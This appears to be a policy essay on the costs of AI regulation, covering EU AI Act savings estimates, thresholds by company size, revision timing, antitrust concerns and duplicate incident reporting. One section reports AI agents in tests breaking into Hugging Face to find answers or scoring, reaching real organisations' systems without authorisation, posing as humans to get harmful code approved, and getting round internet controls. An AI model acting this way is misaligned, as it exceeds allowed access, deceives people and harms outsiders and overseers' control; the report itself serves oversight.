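CEPS was right about the headline figure, but the share of systems that count as high-risk is still uncertain. Mueller said the debate depended on that share. Voss (2022), in *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, asked the European Parliament to commission a new assessment, partly because he doubted the 10% estimate. If the true share were 20%, the corrected cost would double to €6 billion. Nobody can check the share properly until the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

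### How the Commission calculated the Omnibus savings

In November 2025 the European Commission estimated the savings from its Digital Omnibus on AI, the package that postponed and simplified parts of the Act. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) reports that no reliable calculations of actual compliance costs existed, because most of the Act did not yet apply. The closest thing to a recent study of those costs is a survey the Commission used, which covered companies that had signed the AI Pact, a pledge to follow parts of the Act early. Only 44 replied, and almost half of them had more than 750 employees, so the results are a poor guide to costs for smaller companies and those that didn't volunteer.

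| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving a year |
|---|---|---|
| Drop companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay high-risk duties until technical standards are ready | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| Simplify documents for companies just too large to count as small | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Stop requiring registration of systems exempt from high-risk status | 1,485 companies × €100 | €0.15 million |

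More than half of the maximum saving depends on the €1,000 in the first row. Of those who answered the survey question on training costs, 36% put the extra cost at up to €10,000 a year and 17% at up to €50,000. The Commission reasoned that an average company would pay much less, since large firms have more staff to train and many companies would train their staff anyway. That is sensible, but €1,000 is still a guess, and if the true figure were €500, this part of the saving would halve.

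The 34% in the second row is the estimated rise in costs if companies had to comply without technical standards. The survey percentages imply that only 15 or 30 companies answered this question. Counting the 40% who gave no figure as expecting no increase reproduces the Commission's average exactly, so the Commission seems to have done this. Leaving those companies out would raise the average to about 57% and the saving to roughly €113–340 million.

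The third row seems to contain an arithmetic error. The Commission started with 38,000 companies and assumed that 41% use AI, a third of those develop it, and a tenth of those developers have high-risk systems. This gives about 520 companies and a saving of €1 million. The published figure of 1,250 companies seems to come from leaving out the 41%.

Eunews (2025) attributed savings of at least €225 million a year to simpler documentation for smaller companies. That figure is almost exactly the sum of the first and third rows, so nearly all of the savings came from dropping the training duty for companies of every size. The European Commission (2025) advertised savings of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that figure also covers its changes to data and cybersecurity law.

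The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) calls the estimates simplistic and one-sided. The table does leave out any harm that the delayed duties would have prevented. Its figures are also for the Commission's proposal. The final law kept a weaker version of the training duty, so companies will probably save less than the table shows.

Even so, the table shows that a light duty can be expensive when it applies to almost everyone. At €1,000 a company, the training duty would cost about as much as the lower estimate for all the high-risk duties together. In this case, evidence lowered the cost of oversight. The Commission concluded that the training duty was not achieving its purpose, which it could do only because the duty had already taken effect.

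### The same bill for companies of different sizes

Some compliance costs, such as staff training, grow with the company. Others are nearly fixed, because a company with ten employees may need the same safety documents as one with 10,000. A fixed cost of $1 million would usually take a much larger share of the smaller company's revenue.

| Annual revenue | $1 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
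| $5 million | 20% |
| $50 million | 2% |
| $500 million | 0.2% |
| $50 billion | 0.002% |

A duty that costs $1 million to meet could easily wipe out the profit of a company with $5 million in revenue, but it would be a minor expense for a company with $500 million. California's SB 53 addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million duty would take less than 0.2% of a covered company's revenue.

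The EU made the opposite choice in 2021. The European Commission expected small firms with high-risk applications to pay about as much as large ones, but argued against exempting them because a small software company can affect millions of people. The argument is a good one in the case of hiring software, because rejection harms an applicant just as much when the software's developer is small. The EU has since eased the burden on smaller companies with simpler documents and lower fines.

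Revenue is a poor measure of danger. As training becomes cheaper, a small developer can build models that only the largest companies could have built a few years earlier. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a company can afford. A laboratory that has raised $2 billion from investors but sells nothing would fall below the $500 million threshold, although it could easily pay for an audit.

A threshold may also protect small developers without protecting small customers. If a hospital or recruitment firm buys a model from a large developer, the developer can raise its prices or ask the customer to document how it uses the model. A company that crosses the threshold also takes on the full cost of compliance at once. Few companies would give up growth to avoid a $1 million cost, but a $50 million cost would take 10% of revenue at the threshold.

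Bommasani and colleagues advise lawmakers to update thresholds, and to replace the measure they are based on if it stops serving its purpose. A government could also keep the safety duty for small developers but pay for their tests. Taxpayers would then bear the fixed cost, which seems fair where the public gets most of the protection.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers some evidence of how new duties affect small software producers. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attributed the disappearance of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and found that the number of new apps fell by about half.

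The apps that left may have had few users, or may have collected data they had no good reason to hold, so their number probably overstates the loss. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can know which of the missing apps would have become popular. But the GDPR applies to almost any app that handles personal data, while the AI Act's heaviest duties apply to a minority of systems. One person can also build an app for very little money, so even a modest legal bill may determine whether it is worth releasing.

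The GDPR findings are therefore most relevant to small companies that build products such as hiring or credit software. They are a weak guide to frontier developers, who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before they pay for any compliance.

### Delay and relearning

Large developers are likely to lose more from delay than from paperwork. Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a year to a developer's sales and be replaced after six months. If a government test delays its release by 30 days but doesn't delay its successor, the developer loses about $82 million in sales. If the successor is delayed too, the developer recovers some of this later. Customers also wait a month for a better product, which is worse for them unless the test finds a fault that would have hurt them.

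Officials can reduce delays by testing while the developer finishes its own checks. They also need enough testers. The European Commission warned that if member states were slow to approve the bodies that assess high-risk products, companies might have to postpone sales or pay for an assessment in another country.

Frequent revision also costs companies money, because they have to learn the rules again each time. Suppose each revision costs a company €60,000 in legal advice, training and new procedures. A new rule fits the technology well, but as it ages, the yearly cost of the effort it wastes grows by €30,000 each year until the next revision. If lawmakers revise the rule every two years, that yearly cost rises from zero to €60,000 between revisions and averages €30,000.

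| Time between revisions | Relearning, per year | Wasted effort, per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | €60,000 | €15,000 | €75,000 |
| 2 years | €30,000 | €30,000 | €60,000 |
| 4 years | €15,000 | €60,000 | €75,000 |

The cheapest interval between revisions is √(2*R*/*g*) years, where *R* is the cost of relearning the rule and *g* is the yearly growth in waste. If the technology changed four times as fast, the best interval would fall from two years to one. For a small company that pays the same to relearn the rule but has a quarter as much activity under it, the best interval would be four years instead of two. Annual revision may suit frontier developers but be too frequent for everyone else, which is a reason to revise their rules on separate timetables. If an outdated rule also lets the public come to harm, *g* should include that harm, and revision should be more frequent.

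Companies have complained more about unclear rules than about strict ones. In the AI Pact survey, 75% of respondents said ambiguous requirements and a lack of guidance were a challenge. In a consultation of small and medium-sized businesses, 30% said they were unsure of the law's scope or which of its rules applied to them, while 8% mentioned bureaucracy or duplicated procedures. More than half of the AI Pact companies that answered a question about the training duty already trained their staff but had paid extra because they did not know what the duty required.

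Changing a rule can also waste money that companies spent preparing early. In spring 2026, when Colorado's first AI law was still due to take effect in June and its replacement was only a draft, Mondaq advised companies to plan for both. Consumer groups and other critics of the EU's delay objected that companies would have less reason to invest in compliance if they expected the deadline to move. Lawmakers can limit these losses by revising rules on dates announced in advance and letting companies reuse documents prepared under the old rules.

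### The "moat-digging" charge

If compliance costs large companies less relative to their size, they may welcome rules that keep out smaller rivals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC, which enforces American competition law, made this accusation in September 2026, just after Dario Amodei of Anthropic had asked that competitors be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. Ferguson said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge" (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He did not name Anthropic and said he was giving a personal opinion.

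Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes him putting it more briefly: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." In business slang, a moat is anything that protects a company from competitors.

The best reply to the charge that large AI companies use regulation to keep out competitors is that the American frontier laws put most of their burden on those same companies. A new developer can grow to $500 million in revenue before it faces the heaviest duties. Even then, a duty that cost $1 million would add about 0.3% to the costs of a developer that spends $300 million on training a model. Chips and electricity are much larger barriers to entry.

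This reply would be weaker if a law required companies to get a licence before training any model, or if training became cheap. In August, Ferguson said that the cost of building a competitive model appeared to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream*. If a new company could enter the market for $10 million, a fixed $1 million duty would add 10% to that cost.

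The charge is more convincing against a broad antitrust exemption. Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. An agreement among the leading developers to postpone new models for six months might make the public safer, but it would look much like a cartel, because each developer could save money on development while customers kept paying for the old models.

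Current and former officials from both parties doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption to cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said competition law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

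A 2014 statement by the FTC and the Justice Department supports part of this view. The agencies told companies they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks, as long as they left out prices, output and business plans. By that reasoning, two developers could warn each other about a new way to defeat their safeguards. Mondaq notes that the statement does not necessarily cover agreements on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether such agreements need special protection.

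Legislators can accept one request without the other. They could regulate frontier developers, let them exchange warnings under existing law, and leave any decision to slow the whole industry to a public authority. A public decision would address the objection of Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, to rules written by a few companies "behind an antitrust waiver".

### When tests harm outsiders

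In the summer of 2026, tests of AI systems endangered people and organisations that had no part in them. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test, looking for the test's answers or its scoring method. METR later investigated and found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic found three cases in which models had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The company blamed misconfigured test environments.

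In early August, AISI reported that agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities and posed as a human to persuade someone to approve harmful code for a live website. Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said that the actions had failed and that AISI had quickly stopped them.

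AISI's rate was about 8% (95% interval roughly 4.5% to 14.4%), and Anthropic's was about one in 47,000. These rates can't be used to compare how dangerous the tests were, because AISI counted unsanctioned actions even when they failed, while Anthropic reported only successful access to outside systems. Many of Anthropic's runs may also have had no route to the internet.

Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work. Anthropic stopped the affected evaluations while it added safeguards. It said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. For two weeks, OpenAI paused part of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. In September, after an agent in a training run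 got round its internet controls, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India.

These pauses reduced the immediate danger but also stopped some of the tests that developers and governments use to learn what a model can do. A model that attacks outsiders during a test might also do so in ordinary use, and the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal was doing a routine research task. Opponents of oversight could cite the accidents as a reason to test less, but developers would then have fewer chances to discover this behaviour under supervision.

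Testing is safer when agents are kept off the internet unless a test needs it, and when someone watches each run and can stop it at once. Testing on a copy of a website is safer than testing on the real one, but building the copy costs more and the model may recognise it as a test. At present a developer or government gets the information from a risky test, while an organisation like Hugging Face has to clean up after the attack. The law could make testers pay for damage to outsiders.

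Duplicating dangerous tests increases the expected number of breaches. At Anthropic's rate, 100,000 runs would lead to about two breaches. If five governments each demanded their own 100,000 runs, the total would be about eleven. Some repetition is worth this risk because a second tester may find what the first missed. But governments should not repeat a dangerous test merely because they cannot agree on a format for sharing its results.

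### Reporting once to several authorities

From January 2027, a frontier developer may also have to report the same incident to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, whose deadlines are not all the same. In Europe, data protection and cybersecurity laws can apply to the incident too. Companies told the European Commission that staff were spending their time reporting emergencies when they should have been dealing with them.

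Reporting fatigue occurs when people have to file or read so many reports that they become less careful. Companies may copy old answers or decide that a borderline incident does not count. The Commission cites complex requirements and limited awareness as reasons companies underreport cybersecurity incidents. Duplicate reporting requirements can therefore reduce the evidence that reports are meant to provide.

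Broad reporting rules can burden officials too. Suppose a regulator can investigate 1,000 reports a year. Under a narrow rule, it receives 1,000 reports, 40 of them serious, and investigates them all. Under a broad rule, it receives 10,000, of which 60 are serious. If staff choose 1,000 at random, they will investigate only about six of the serious ones. To match the narrow rule, they would need to sort the reports well enough to include 40 of the 60 serious ones in the 1,000 they investigate.

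For cybersecurity incidents, the Commission proposes a single European website that would pass each report to every authority entitled to it, an approach it calls "report once, share many". Suppose an incident now requires four reports of eight hours each. A shared form that takes eight hours, plus an hour for each authority's extra questions, would cut the work from 32 hours to 12. Some businesses worried about having to learn another system, and others feared that one website holding so many reports would attract hackers. The extra training is a minor burden if the old forms disappear, but the security objection is serious.

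American states could share a reporting form without passing identical laws. They could agree on common questions, such as what happened, which model was involved and who might be in danger, and each state could add its own. Bommasani and colleagues think states can try out new policies while making their rules more alike, and they consider greater consistency critical to reducing the burden on developers.

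Under mutual recognition, one government accepts a report or audit prepared for another. This saves the most work when the governments impose similar duties. If the duties differ, companies will choose the most lenient authority and expect the others to accept its approval. A government can prevent this by recognising only tests at least as demanding as its own and by keeping the right to ask for the full results.

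Governments should also stop collecting reports that nobody uses. A regulator could publish how many reports of each kind its staff read and how many led to a decision, and legislators could end a reporting duty that had produced nothing for two or three years. For records that matter only after a rare disaster, a developer could instead keep the detailed logs and hand them over when asked, which would preserve the evidence without sending officials thousands of files.

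A reporting requirement can also be worth keeping because it costs so little. The Commission proposed to drop the requirement that companies register systems that operate in high-risk areas but that the companies had judged exempt. Registration takes about two and a half hours, and removing it would save up to €148,500 a year across the EU. Niestadt records that consumer groups and data protection authorities objected. They had good reason to, since regulators could use the register to see which companies had exempted their own systems, at a cost of about €100 per registration.
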